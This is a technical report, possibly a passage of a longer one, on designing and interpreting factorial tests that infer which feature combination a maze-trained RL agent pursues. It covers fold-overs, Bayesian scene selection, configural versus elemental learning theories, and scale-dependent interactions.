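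The partial fold-over works only if there are no interactions among three or more features. Suppose the agent pursues any number of red stars, but only at the right-hand wall. It approaches the object in ++++ and +++− and in none of the other ten cells. A model with only main effects and two-way interactions fits all 12 rates exactly, yet it estimates a main effect of 20 points for count and a colour × count interaction of −20, although count makes no difference to this agent. The model's predictions are wrong only in cells that the experimenter left out. For example, it predicts a rate of 50% for a single blue star at the right-hand wall, where the true rate is 10%. An experimenter who suspects a goal with three requirements should therefore run all eight new cells.

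### Reversing every feature in a resolution III fraction

Reversing all signs is useful when the defining relation has words of odd length. Take the eight-cell design for five features with D = AB and E = AC, where E is size and the defining relation is I = ABD = ACE = BCDE. A full fold-over changes the signs of the two three-letter words and leaves BCDE alone. Every two-way interaction that was added to a main effect in the first batch is subtracted from it in the second. Averaging the batches gives the main effects, and half their difference gives the interactions. For the agent that pursues red stars, the results are:

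| Feature | First batch | Reversed batch | Average | Half the difference | What the half-difference contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, colour | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | BD + CE |
| B, shape | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | AD |
| C, position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | AE |
| D, count | 40 | −40 | 0 | 40 | AB |
| E, size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | AC |

The false effect of count disappears, and the colour × shape interaction appears in its place. The 16 cells together have the defining relation I = BCDE, so the design has resolution IV. The two-way interactions among shape, position, count and size are still aliased with each other in pairs.

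Starting with this eight-cell fraction makes sense only if eight cells might be enough. An experimenter who expects to need 16 is better off using the resolution V design with E = ABCD, which separates all ten two-way interactions. Folding over the fraction also brings the total to 16 cells but separates only four of the interactions.

Chen's results cover a fold-over planned before the first batch, but not one chosen after seeing its data. If the experimenter adds cells only when an estimate looks large, some of those estimates will be large by chance, and averaging them with the new data keeps part of the error. The experimenter can guard against this by writing down beforehand which estimates would trigger which extra cells, and by checking that the new cells show the effect by themselves.

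### Can a different analysis replace new cells?

Wu (2017), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, argues that aliased effects can be separated without more runs, contrary to what statisticians had thought. His method describes the data with *conditional main effects*, such as the effect of colour on stars alone. For the agent that pursues red stars, that effect is 80 points. That effect and a shape effect of 40 points reproduce all eight rates in the four-feature test. The explanation with position × count needs three effects, so choosing the explanation with fewer effects gives the right answer here.

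But both explanations imply the same eight rates, so only the preference for short descriptions decides between them. Wu's own example, a filtration experiment, shows the risk. It appears to be the one from Montgomery's textbook, since it has the same design and the same five large effects. The new analysis attributes the estimate for AC + BD to BD, but the full set of 16 runs had shown that it came from AC. Conditional effects describe an interaction well once the experimenter has identified it, and they can suggest which cells to add.

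### Choosing the next scene by expected information

Fold-overs add a fixed set of cells. An experimenter can instead choose each new scene according to what the earlier ones have shown. Bayesian experimental design does this by giving each possible explanation a probability and calculating how much a scene should reduce the uncertainty:

expected information gain = H(now) − average H(after the result)

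H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is zero when one explanation is certain.

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to simulated players of a planning game, who pay to reveal rewards in a branching tree and then choose a path. The aim was to infer how many steps a player looks ahead and how many revealed rewards it remembers. Trees with two levels gave essentially no information about either, and deeper trees generally gave more.

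They conclude that the most informative tree isn't always the best for recovering the true values. When they inferred only the planning horizon, a six-level tree had the highest expected gain, but a five-level tree recovered the horizon in 100% of cases, against 67% for the six-level tree. This evidence is thin because every accuracy in that comparison is a multiple of one third, which suggests very few simulated data sets, and because the six-level tree was slightly more accurate in their larger simulation (72% against 69%). They also report perfect recovery of one type of player in the two-level tree. A procedure that always named that type would also score perfectly, so accuracy for a single favoured explanation is a poor way to choose a test.

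Dubey and colleagues ranked a fixed set of trees and left adaptive selection to later work. In their game, the rewards are known and the player's planning ability is unknown, whereas in a goal test the goal is unknown. To adapt their approach, the experimenter would need to replace the planning parameters with a list of possible goals, and the trees with test scenes. The experimenter would also need the probability that the agent reaches the object for every goal and scene, based on separate measurements of competence and accidental contact. If competence is unknown too, Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no choice of scenes can identify the goal without further assumptions.

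A constructed example shows what such a method could add. Suppose an agent in the four-feature test approached the object only in the trained cell. As explained earlier, five conjunctive goals fit this result: four that require three of the features and one that requires all four. If they are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The possible next scenes differ greatly in value:

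| Next scene | Goals that lead the agent to approach | Expected gain from one episode | From many episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scene again | all five | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One feature changed | the one that doesn't require that feature | 0.36 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Three features changed | none | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The best plan is to change one feature at a time and stop when the agent approaches. This takes 2.8 scenes on average, and at most four, to identify the goal. The partial fold-over with colour held at + does worse. One of its four cells changes three features and provides no information, and none of the four can distinguish a goal that ignores colour from one that requires all four features.

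This efficiency depends on the list of goals. An agent that also approaches three blue discs at the right-hand wall, perhaps because it learned to pursue them in an earlier stage of training, has a goal that isn't on the list. The method gives that scene an expected gain of zero, so it would never select the scene. Using randomly chosen scenes in some episodes gives the experimenter a chance to discover such behaviour.

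## What an interaction between two features says about the goal

Separating the effects of two features gives an experimenter a main effect for each feature and an interaction between them. Inferring the agent's goal from these three numbers is harder than predicting the numbers from a known goal, because different goals can produce the same numbers.

### From goals to patterns

The next table compares three agents from the start of this report with two new ones, giving rates and effects as proportions instead of percentages. The first four agents reach an object in 0.9 of episodes if their goal leads to it and in 0.1 otherwise. For the fifth, red colour and star shape each raise the rate by 0.4.

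| What the agent pursues | Red star | Red disc | Blue star | Blue disc | Colour effect | Shape effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red objects (colour only) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Red stars (both required) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Anything red or star-shaped (either suffices) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Red stars and blue discs (features must match) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
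| Red and star-shaped objects, each to a degree (graded) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Take the agent that accepts anything red or star-shaped. Changing a star from blue to red makes no difference, because the agent already goes to blue stars. Changing a disc from blue to red raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.9. Therefore

colour effect: (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4

interaction: (0 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.4

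The negative interaction means that each feature matters less when the other is present.

For the agent whose features must match, changing a star from blue to red raises the rate by 0.8, but changing a disc from blue to red lowers it by 0.8. The colour effect is (0.8 − 0.8) / 2 = 0, and the interaction is (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.8. An experimenter who looked only at the main effects would conclude that this agent ignores both colour and shape, when it actually responds only to the combination of the two.

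Such a pattern is easier to imagine when the two features belong to different things. Suppose an agent trains with red stars in red rooms and blue stars in blue rooms, and a star of the wrong colour brings no reward. A test that crosses star colour with room colour would give the matching pattern. The agent may have learned to look for a star that matches the room's colour, or it may have memorized two rewarded combinations. A green star in a green room can distinguish these, because only an agent that learned to match colours has a reason to approach it.

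The graded pattern is ambiguous too. The agent may be moderately attracted to any object with one trained feature, or it may follow colour in half of the mazes and shape in the other half, depending on where it starts. Either behaviour would produce rates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. To tell them apart, the experimenter can put a red disc and then a blue star in the same place in the same maze. A moderately attracted agent, whose two attempts are independent, reaches both objects in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of mazes. An agent that switches between colour and shape reaches both in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.

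### Conditional effects

An interaction is a difference between differences, which is hard to picture. The conditional effects from which it comes, such as the effect of colour on stars alone, are easier to read. They follow directly from the main effect and the interaction:

effect of colour on stars = colour effect + interaction

effect of colour on discs = colour effect − interaction

| Pattern | Colour, on stars | Colour, on discs | Shape, on red objects | Shape, on blue objects |
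|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both required | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Features must match | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Graded | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For the agent that pursues red stars, painting a star red raises the rate by 0.8, while painting an object of another shape red doesn't change it. The main effect of 0.4 is the average of these two effects and doesn't describe any change the experimenter could make to a scene. Reporting the conditional effects makes this clear, and readers can check them against the cells.

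Conditional effects are less precise than main effects and interactions because they use two cells instead of all four. With 100 episodes per cell and rates near 0.1 or 0.9, the standard error is about 0.042 for a conditional effect and 0.03 for a main effect or an interaction. Suppose the effect of colour is 0.12 on stars and 0.06 on discs. The interaction is (0.12 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.03, just one standard error from zero, so there is no good reason to think the two effects differ. A common mistake is to conclude that colour matters only for stars, because its effect on stars is nearly three standard errors from zero and its effect on discs is less than one and a half. The experimenter should use the interaction to decide whether the conditional effects differ, and the conditional effects to explain how.

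With three features, the conditional effect of one is defined at a particular level of each of the other two. The effect of colour on a star at the right-hand wall is A + AB + AC + ABC. For the agent that pursues red stars only at that wall, each term is 0.2, so the effect is 0.8. In the other three settings (a star at the left-hand wall and a disc at either wall), the terms cancel and colour has no effect.

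### Goals with a fallback

Suppose an agent goes to a red object whenever there is one, and to a star only if nothing in the room is red. If each scene contains one object, this agent reaches the red star, the red disc and the blue star in 90% of the episodes where each appears, and the blue disc in 10%. An agent that accepts anything red or star-shaped, without preferring either, has the same rates, so single-object episodes can't distinguish the two agents, however many are run.

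The agents behave differently when they have to choose between objects. The next table gives the share of episodes in which each agent would reach the first object of a pair before the second if both were equally far away. Each agent is assumed to touch the wrong object first in a fifth of episodes, as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, so a full preference for the first object gives a share of 0.8.

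| Pair | Either suffices | Red first, star shape as a fallback | Red first, star shape as a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red disc against blue star | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Red star against blue star | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Red star against red disc | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The ordinary conflict test, the red disc against the blue star, is the best pair for detecting a fallback. The red star against the blue star is less informative, because an agent might prefer the red star for having two attractive features instead of one, without ranking colour above shape.

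A clear preference for the red disc doesn't show that colour always comes first, because the agent may only value red somewhat more than star shape. Moving the red disc further away can distinguish the two cases. An agent with a strict priority will still go to the disc, while an agent with a graded preference will at some point turn to the nearer blue star. Suppose the disc is worth twice as much as the star, and each extra step reduces an object's worth by 5%, the rate at which Brown and Young discounted later rewards. The agent then switches once the disc is 14 or more steps further away than the star, since 0.95¹⁴ is just under ½. In an 8×8 maze without detours, opposite corners are only 14 steps apart, so the disc can be at most 13 steps further away than the star and the agent would never switch. The experimenter needs a larger maze to see the difference.

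Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe two agents that may differ in this way. Both were trained on a white line and strongly preferred blue lines. When they had to choose between a red line and a green line, neither of which is visible in the blue channel, one could no longer navigate, while the other still could. The second agent was evidently using something else, either the line shape or another channel. The researchers found both by searching 512 agents for outliers, so the pair shows that agents with the same first choice can differ in this way, but not how often they do.

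A similar question arises for the agent, mentioned earlier, that preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. They suggest that the line shape mattered more to it than green did. Suppose the line shape, the green channel and the red channel are worth L, G and R to this agent, and the values add up. Yellow uses both channels, so the two preferences imply

G + L > R + L, so G > R

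R + L > R + G, so L > G

The order is therefore L > G > R. This fits both an agent that always puts shape first and an agent for which green and red together outweigh shape. To decide between them, the experimenter would need to test the yellow gem against a line that is visible in neither the red nor the green channel. A blue line would work in principle, but against a black background it appears only in the blue channel, which the training goal never used, so the agent might not recognize it as a line.

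### When one feature switches another on

A feature of the scene can determine whether another feature matters, without being part of what the agent pursues. Suppose training included unrewarded blue stars, but only at the right-hand wall. The agent may have learned to reject blue objects there and never learned to reject anything elsewhere:

| | Right-hand wall | Left-hand wall |
|---|---|---|
| **Red star** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
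| **Blue star** | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Colour has an effect of 0.8 at the right-hand wall and 0 at the left, so its main effect is 0.4 and the interaction is +0.4. The average rate is 0.5 at the right-hand wall and 0.9 at the left, so position has an effect of −0.4.

An agent that requires both the colour red and the right-hand wall has a colour effect of 0.4, a position effect of 0.4 and an interaction of +0.4. The other pattern differs only in having a negative position effect, so a positive interaction alone isn't evidence of a conjunctive goal. The negative position effect is easy to misread as a dislike of the right-hand wall. The conditional effects describe this pattern better, since being at the right-hand wall makes no difference for red stars and lowers the rate for blue stars by 0.8.

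These four rates can't show which feature determines whether the other matters. They fit an agent that looks for red at the right-hand wall and takes anything elsewhere, but they also fit an agent that has learned to avoid only blue stars at the right-hand wall. Placing a green star at that wall can separate these explanations, since an agent looking for red there will ignore it, while one avoiding only blue stars there will approach it.

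The number of objects can also change how an agent behaves. One of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 agents had trained to reach a white line, but it lost much of its skill when a maze contained two of them. Testing such an agent with pairs of objects may reveal more about its response to a second object than about its response to colour or shape.

### Elemental and configural theories

Psychologists have long studied how animals respond to new combinations of things they have learned about. If a light and a tone have always appeared together before food, an animal's response to the light alone depends on what it learned about the pair. The two main families of theories about this learning lead to different predictions for an agent trained on red stars.

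*Elemental* theories hold that each feature acquires its own link to the reward and that the links add up. In the best known, the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, the strength V of every feature present on a trial changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

where λ is 1 if the reward arrives and 0 if it doesn't, ΣV is the total strength of all the features present, and α and β are learning rates for the feature and the reward. During training on red stars, the strengths of red and star shape grow together until their sum reaches 1. If both features learn equally fast, each ends at 0.5.

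*Configural* theories hold that the learner links the reward to the whole combination. In the theory that John Pearce published in 1987, the red star as a unit acquires a strength of 1, and other objects receive part of it according to their similarity to the red star. Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025), in *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, write the similarity of two combinations as

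S = (number of shared features / √(n₁n₂))ᵈ

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of features in the two combinations, and a larger d means sharper discrimination. With Pearce's own similarity rule, d is 2. A red disc shares one of the red star's two features, so its similarity is (½)² = ¼.

To compare the theories, suppose that the approach rate is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the strength:

| | Elemental | Configural (d = 2) |
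|---|---|---|
| Red star | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Red disc | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Blue star | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Blue disc | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Colour effect | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shape effect | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | 0 | +0.2 |

The theories predict the same main effects, so only the interaction separates them. The elemental theory predicts the graded pattern in the first table. If the agent learns about shape three times as fast as about colour, the red disc drops to 0.3 and the blue star rises to 0.7, but the interaction stays at zero.

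The configural prediction depends on d. The interaction is 0 when d is 1, 0.2 when d is 2 and 0.3 when d is 3. As d grows, it approaches 0.4, the value for a goal that requires both features. The prediction also depends on what counts as a feature. If the room is a third feature, common to all the scenes, a red disc shares two of three features with the training scene, and the interaction at d = 2 falls from 0.2 to 0.09.

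An amended version of elemental theory makes the contrast even less clear by adding an extra element for each pair of features that occur together. If the agent learns about red, star shape and this extra element equally fast, each ends with a strength of ⅓, and the interaction is 0.13. A moderate positive interaction is therefore evidence against the simple elemental theory, but it doesn't establish that the agent learned about the object as a whole.

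### Evidence from people and animals

Neither theory is right in general. Soto, Gershman and Niv (2014), in *Explaining Compound Generalization in Associative and Causal Learning*, conclude that how people and animals generalize to new combinations depends on circumstances such as the type of signal. Responses to two signals tend to add up if they come from different senses, such as a light and a tone, but often don't if both come from the same sense. Signals that are close together in space or time also favour configural learning. Similarity between signals doesn't always have the expected effect, and Soto and colleagues developed their own model partly to explain the exceptions.

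An object's colour and shape are both visual and occupy the same place, so an animal would be more likely to treat them as a unit than the object's colour and the room's colour. It is an open question whether this holds for a neural network, but a factorial test can answer it by comparing the interaction between the object's colour and shape with the interaction between the object's colour and the room's colour.

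Soto and colleagues also point out that both kinds of theory need some representation of both single features and combinations. The more important difference is how much learning carries over from one combination to another. An interaction measures this carry-over, not whether the network has a separate detector for red stars.

Brudan and colleagues compared the theories in an experiment that resembles a test of recombined objects. After exclusions, 174 people predicted how an imaginary creature would react to foods. Two of the foods, A and B, each usually led to the same reaction when shown alone. One group then saw A alone 16 times without the reaction, and another saw A and B together 16 times without it. By the end, only two people in the whole experiment still predicted the reaction.

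The researchers then showed A alone against a new background. People who had seen the pair were far more likely to go back to predicting the reaction. The simple Rescorla–Wagner model can't explain this, because the trials with the pair should have removed A's own strength. In Pearce's theory, those trials mainly change the pair's strength and leave A's own strength in place. Pearce's theory also fitted the responses best overall. But each person had only one trial in the final test.

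An experimenter could adapt this procedure to an agent. The agent first trains on red discs and blue stars in separate episodes, with a reward for each. The experimenter tests it on red stars, continues training with red stars that bring no reward until it ignores them, and then tests it on red discs:

| Strength | Elemental | Configural (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Red star, before the unrewarded training | 1 | 0.5 |
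| Red disc, after the unrewarded training | 0.5 | 0.88 |

In the elemental theory, red and star shape each start with a strength of 0.5, so the red star has a strength of 1. The unrewarded training reduces both features to zero, so the red disc keeps only the 0.5 from its shape. In the configural theory, the red star gets ¼ from each rewarded object. During the unrewarded training it acquires its own strength of −0.5, and a quarter of that carries over to the red disc, which keeps 0.875.

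While the red star is unrewarded in training, the agent needs another source of reward. Brudan and colleagues kept pairing another food with a reaction, because people otherwise stop responding very quickly. For the agent, a rewarded green cross in the same maze would make a detour to the red star a waste of time. Reaching the red star also must not end the episode. Otherwise, if every step carries a penalty, as in Brown and Young's mazes, the agent would learn to go to the worthless star just to stop losing points.

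A standard factorial test can't separate adding from averaging, another difference psychologists draw between the two theories. *Affect-congruent attention modulates generalized reward expectations* found that people tended to value new pairs of cues at the average of their separate values instead of the sum, and it links averaging to configural models. But if every object has exactly one colour and one shape, the average is always half the sum, so both rules predict no interaction. Separating the two rules would require objects with different numbers of features, such as a red star and a grey star.

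### Which theory the maze evidence favours

Brown and Young's additive model of how agents acquire preferences is an elemental theory, and they note that it strongly resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model. They mention Pearce's theory as a different approach that might inspire future models, but they do not test it.

Their two-stage agents seem at first to support the elemental account. Training on a red diamond before a red cross limited how much they came to value crosses. The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts this because red already has some strength when the second stage begins, which leaves less for the cross to gain. But Pearce's theory predicts it too:

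| Strength of | Elemental, red cross only | Elemental, red diamond first | Configural, red cross only | Configural, red diamond first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Red ring | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

In both theories, training on the red diamond first lowers the strength of the blue cross and raises that of the red ring. Both also predict that the order of the two stages matters if the goals share a feature and not otherwise, which is what Brown and Young found. The elemental theory predicts a larger drop for the blue cross (a half instead of a quarter), which fits their description of the cross's value as much weaker. But they measured preferences with Elo scores, which aren't directly comparable to the predicted strengths.

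Their additive fit achieved 88% of the error reduction of a fit with one value per object, but this doesn't settle the question either. A good additive fit can hide a strong interaction, as the earlier example of an agent that pursues exactly one object showed, and the same applies to Pearce's theory. Suppose an agent that follows this theory exactly has trained on one of the 24 objects in their test. That object has a strength of 1, the eight objects that share its colour or its shape have ¼, and the other 15 have 0. The best additive approximation, with one score per colour and one per shape, still accounts for 86% of the variance in these strengths, though Brown and Young used a different measure.

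Two other results are more informative, but they support different conclusions. Adding terms for pairs of features improved predictions for agents left out of the fit, which is evidence against a purely additive account. In the example training curves, however, some agents changed goals without the usual drop in reward. Brown and Young explain that the new goal had a feature to which these agents had already generalized. If the agents had required the exact combination of features in their first goal, they would have had to learn the second from scratch.

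The evidence therefore weakly favours an account in which the effects of colour and shape mostly add together, with some extra value for particular combinations. Pearce's theory and the amended elemental theory both fit this description, and the published results can't distinguish between them. The results make it unlikely that agents trained in these mazes usually require both features, though a few might.

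### One compound goal or several habits

Suppose a test gives the clearest conjunctive pattern, 0.9 for the red star and 0.1 for each of the other three objects. Suppose also that the experimenter has ruled out causes other than the goal, such as the choice of scale, a loss of competence or averaging over agents that differ. Can the experimenter conclude that the agent has a single goal, to reach red stars?

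There is a good case that an agent is pursuing red stars if it reaches them and leaves other objects alone across varied scenes. This behavior meets Shah and colleagues' definition of pursuing a goal, whatever happens inside the network. The description "pursues red stars" is short and predicts what the agent does in all four cells. It also applies in new mazes, where the agent takes routes it has never taken before to the same kind of object.

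The case against is that several simpler habits can agree on the red star and on nothing else in the test. Consider two constructed examples:

- One agent moves towards anything red that it sees from a distance. Once it is near an object, it goes on only if the object is star-shaped, and otherwise turns away. It leaves the red disc at the last moment and never comes near the blue star.
- Another agent has learned to avoid blue things and to avoid discs. It approaches everything else.

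Neither agent needs to combine colour and shape into a single goal. Studies of real agents make such explanations plausible. In Langosco and colleagues' platform game, two parts of the same agent had learned different things about the end of the level. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents found invisible objects much faster than an agent moving at random, so they must have had a way of searching that didn't depend on seeing a goal. Brown and Young found that a single score per object predicts most of an agent's choices, but this doesn't rule out these explanations, because a set of habits can also produce consistent choices.

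Someone who only wants to predict behaviour in more scenes of the same kind can ignore the distinction. It matters for scenes that take the habits apart:

| Test scene | One goal: red stars | Drawn by red, then checks for a star | Avoids blue and avoids discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green cross | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Blue star, with the agent starting next to it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Red disc that turns into a blue star when the agent comes near | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

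The third scene never contains a red star, so an agent with the single goal has no reason to approach. The agent with two habits moves towards the red disc, finds a star when it gets there and goes on. This test is easy to run in a simulator and works best for an agent without memory. The network in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes had no recurrent elements, so each move depended only on the current image and not on what the object had looked like before.

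Each scene needs a control. An agent that starts next to an object will touch it by accident more often than usual, so the experimenter should measure how often the agent touches an invisible object in the same place. Seeing an object change mid-episode is also new to the agent. If the agent still reaches a red star that briefly disappears and comes back, the interruption probably isn't what keeps it from reaching a changed object.

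The agent's path can provide evidence without any new scenes. In the original test, an agent that pursues only red stars should ignore a red disc, while the agent with two habits should walk up to it and turn back. Both have an approach rate of 0.1, but if the experimenter also records how close the agent came to each object, the data from the four cells may already show the difference.

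## Interactions that do not come from the goal

Approach rates can show an interaction between colour and shape even if the agent's goal doesn't combine them. The interaction may come from the scale of measurement, from a combination that the agent can't see or reach, or from averaging over agents with different goals. Any of these can make a goal look conjunctive when it isn't, or hide a conjunctive goal.

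### One agent on two scales

The *log-odds* of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero when p is ½ and, unlike a probability, have no upper or lower limit. Suppose an agent's log-odds of approaching a blue disc are −4, and red colour and star shape each add 3:

| Object | Log-odds | Approach rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue disc | −4 | 0.02 |
| Red disc | −1 | 0.27 |
| Blue star | −1 | 0.27 |
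| Red star | 2 | 0.88 |

Painting the object red raises the approach rate by 0.25 for a disc and by 0.61 for a star, so the interaction on the probability scale is (0.61 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.18. But red raises the log-odds of approach by 3 for both shapes, so the interaction on that scale is zero.

The scales disagree because a step of 3 in log-odds changes the rate a lot near ½ and very little near 0 or 1. Even the sign of the interaction depends on where the agent starts:

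| Log-odds for the blue disc | Blue disc | One trained feature | Red star | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.88 | +0.18 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.99 | −0.25 |

If a longer time limit raised all the log-odds by 3, the first row would turn into the last. An experimenter testing the same agent could then conclude that its goal requires both features under the short limit and that either feature is enough under the long one.

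Rates can also be additive in probability but interact in log-odds. For example, if the rate is 0.62 with both features, 0.32 with either one alone and 0.02 with neither, each feature adds 0.30 to the probability, but the interaction in log-odds is −0.95.

### Interactions that survive any change of scale

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for memory research, where experimenters use the probability of a correct answer to measure something they can't observe, such as the quality of stored information. He imagined an experiment in which this probability falls faster under one condition than under another between 5 and 20 seconds after learning. He then drew four possible rising curves relating quality to probability. With two of the curves, quality also declines faster under the first condition. With another, it declines equally under both, and with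 the last, it declines faster under the second.

An experimenter who knows only that the curve rises can trust only a *crossover* interaction, in which the order of two levels of one feature depends on the other feature. If an agent prefers red among stars but blue among discs, no rising change of scale can make the two colour effects equal, because one is positive and the other negative. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, as it is for log-odds, doesn't help, because it bends upwards in one part and downwards in another.

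Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, give a convenient rule: the smallest of the three effects in a 2×2 design is always uninterpretable. To see why, number the four rates from highest to lowest. Apart from their signs, the two main effects and the interaction are these three quantities, in an order that depends on the agent:

(r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − r₄) / 2

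(r₁ + r₃ − r₂ − r₄) / 2

(r₁ + r₄ − r₂ − r₃) / 2

The top two are positive on every rising scale, because each rate they add can be paired with a lower one that they subtract. The bottom one compares the gap between r₁ and r₂ with the gap between r₃ and r₄, and stretching one end of the scale can change which gap is larger. The bottom one is also never larger in size than either of the others, so an interaction smaller than both main effects must be the bottom one and is therefore removable. This is the case in the first example, where the effects are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.18.

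This comparison relies on the factor of one half in the definition of the interaction. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace it to the statistician Frank Yates. He included it to give all three effects equal precision, and so that adding the interaction to a main effect, or subtracting it from a main effect, would give the conditional effects.

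Applied to the goal patterns from the previous section, the rule gives mixed results:

| Pattern | Interaction in probability | What a change of scale can do |
|---|---|---|
| Features must match | +0.8 | cannot remove it |
| Both required | +0.4 | cannot remove it if the three low rates are exactly equal |
| Either suffices | −0.4 | cannot remove it if the three high rates are exactly equal |
| Graded | 0 | can create one |
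| Colour only | 0 | cannot create one |

In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call cases like "both required" and "either suffices" *borderline nonremovable*. They warn that failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish that rates are exactly equal, especially when they are close to the lowest or highest possible value.

An agent that only adds features can appear to have a conjunctive goal. For example, suppose an agent's log-odds of approaching a blue disc are −8, and each trained feature (red or star-shaped) adds 5. Its approach rates are 0.88 for the red star, 0.05 for the red disc and the blue star, and almost zero for the blue disc. If it also touches any object by accident in 10% of episodes, the rates become 0.89, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.10. With 100 episodes per cell, the 0.04 difference between the blue disc and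 either single-feature object is no larger than its standard error. With 1,000 episodes per cell, the standard error falls to about 0.015, which is small enough to reveal the difference.

An easier test is to make every object more attractive, for example by placing it closer to the agent. If this adds 3 to all the log-odds, the additive agent will approach the red disc in half the episodes, while an agent that requires both features will still ignore it.

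Researchers often overlook whether an interaction is removable. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant 2×2 interactions in the 2008 volume of a journal on ageing and classified only four as nonremovable. They also asked 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, to judge conclusions based on such interactions, and only four recognized a removable interaction.

### Choosing a scale for a claim about a goal

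Probability is a suitable scale for claims about what the agent will do, such as "This agent reaches red stars and leaves red discs alone", because predicting the agent's behaviour requires the rates themselves. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to interpreting an interaction in the observed measure, as long as nobody assumes that it also holds for an underlying process.

Log-odds are a suitable scale for claims about how much the agent values a combination. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Brown and Young used to score their objects, the difference between two objects' scores corresponds to the log-odds of choosing one over the other. If the model is right, an interaction in value is an interaction in log-odds. But their 90% accuracy on held-out pairs measures only how often the scores predicted the more popular object. Any rising curve from score differences to choice probabilities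 that is symmetrical around ½ would make the same predictions from the same scores, so this result supports the use of scores but not log-odds in particular.

Other mechanisms call for other scales. Suppose an agent has two unrelated habits: one takes it to a red object in half of the episodes, and the other takes it to a star in half. It also touches any object by accident in 10%. It misses a red star only if neither habit works and no accident happens, so its rates are:

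red star: 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.775

red disc or blue star: 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

blue disc: 0.10

The interaction is −0.11 in probability and −0.68 in log-odds, even though the habits are independent. It is zero only on the scale −ln(1 − rate), where the effects of independent causes add.

Accidental contact also distorts log-odds. If the agent from the start of this section touches any object by accident in 10% of the episodes in which it wouldn't otherwise have approached, its rates change from 0.88, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.02 to 0.89, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.12. These have an interaction of 0.70 in log-odds, where there was none before. With an accident rate of q and an observed rate of r, the experimenter can recover the original rate as

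p = (r − q) / (1 − q)

Rates of exactly 0 or 1 cause another problem because their log-odds are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of episodes with an approach and the number without. Zero approaches in 100 episodes then gives log-odds of −5.3, but zero in 1,000 gives −7.6, so the size of an interaction can depend on how many episodes were run. It is safer to report the rates themselves for such cells.

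Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single proper scale exists and suggest trying several plausible ones. An interaction with the same sign on all of them is more credible, but agreement between two scales isn't enough, as the example of the agent with two unrelated habits shows.

They also describe a procedure called *matching*, which depends less on the choice of scale. To compare forgetting in young and old people, a researcher first finds how long each person must study to recall half of a list after an hour, then varies the delay. With an agent, the experimenter can move the star further away until the agent approaches a blue star as rarely as a blue disc, then paint both objects red. For the agent in the first table, moving the star might lower the log-odds of approaching it by 3. The agent would then approach both blue objects at a rate of 0.02 and both red objects at a rate of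 0.27, so colour would have the same effect on both shapes. If the agent had approached the red star more often than the red disc, no change of scale could have removed the difference, because the two shapes started from the same rate. The comparison is fair only if distance affects red and blue stars equally.

### Additive conjoint measurement

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published *additive conjoint measurement*, a theory that does not require choosing a scale. It can be used to test whether some order-preserving change of scale would turn each approach rate into a score for the object's colour plus a score for its shape. If such scores exist, the order of the rates must satisfy certain cancellation conditions, so called because each is derived by cancelling terms that appear on both sides of an inequality.

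*Single cancellation* uses one common term. If the agent approaches red stars more often than blue stars, then

red + star > blue + star

where each word stands for a score. Cancelling "star" leaves red > blue, so the agent must also approach red discs more often than blue discs. The same applies to any two shapes across all colours. Only a crossover interaction violates this condition.

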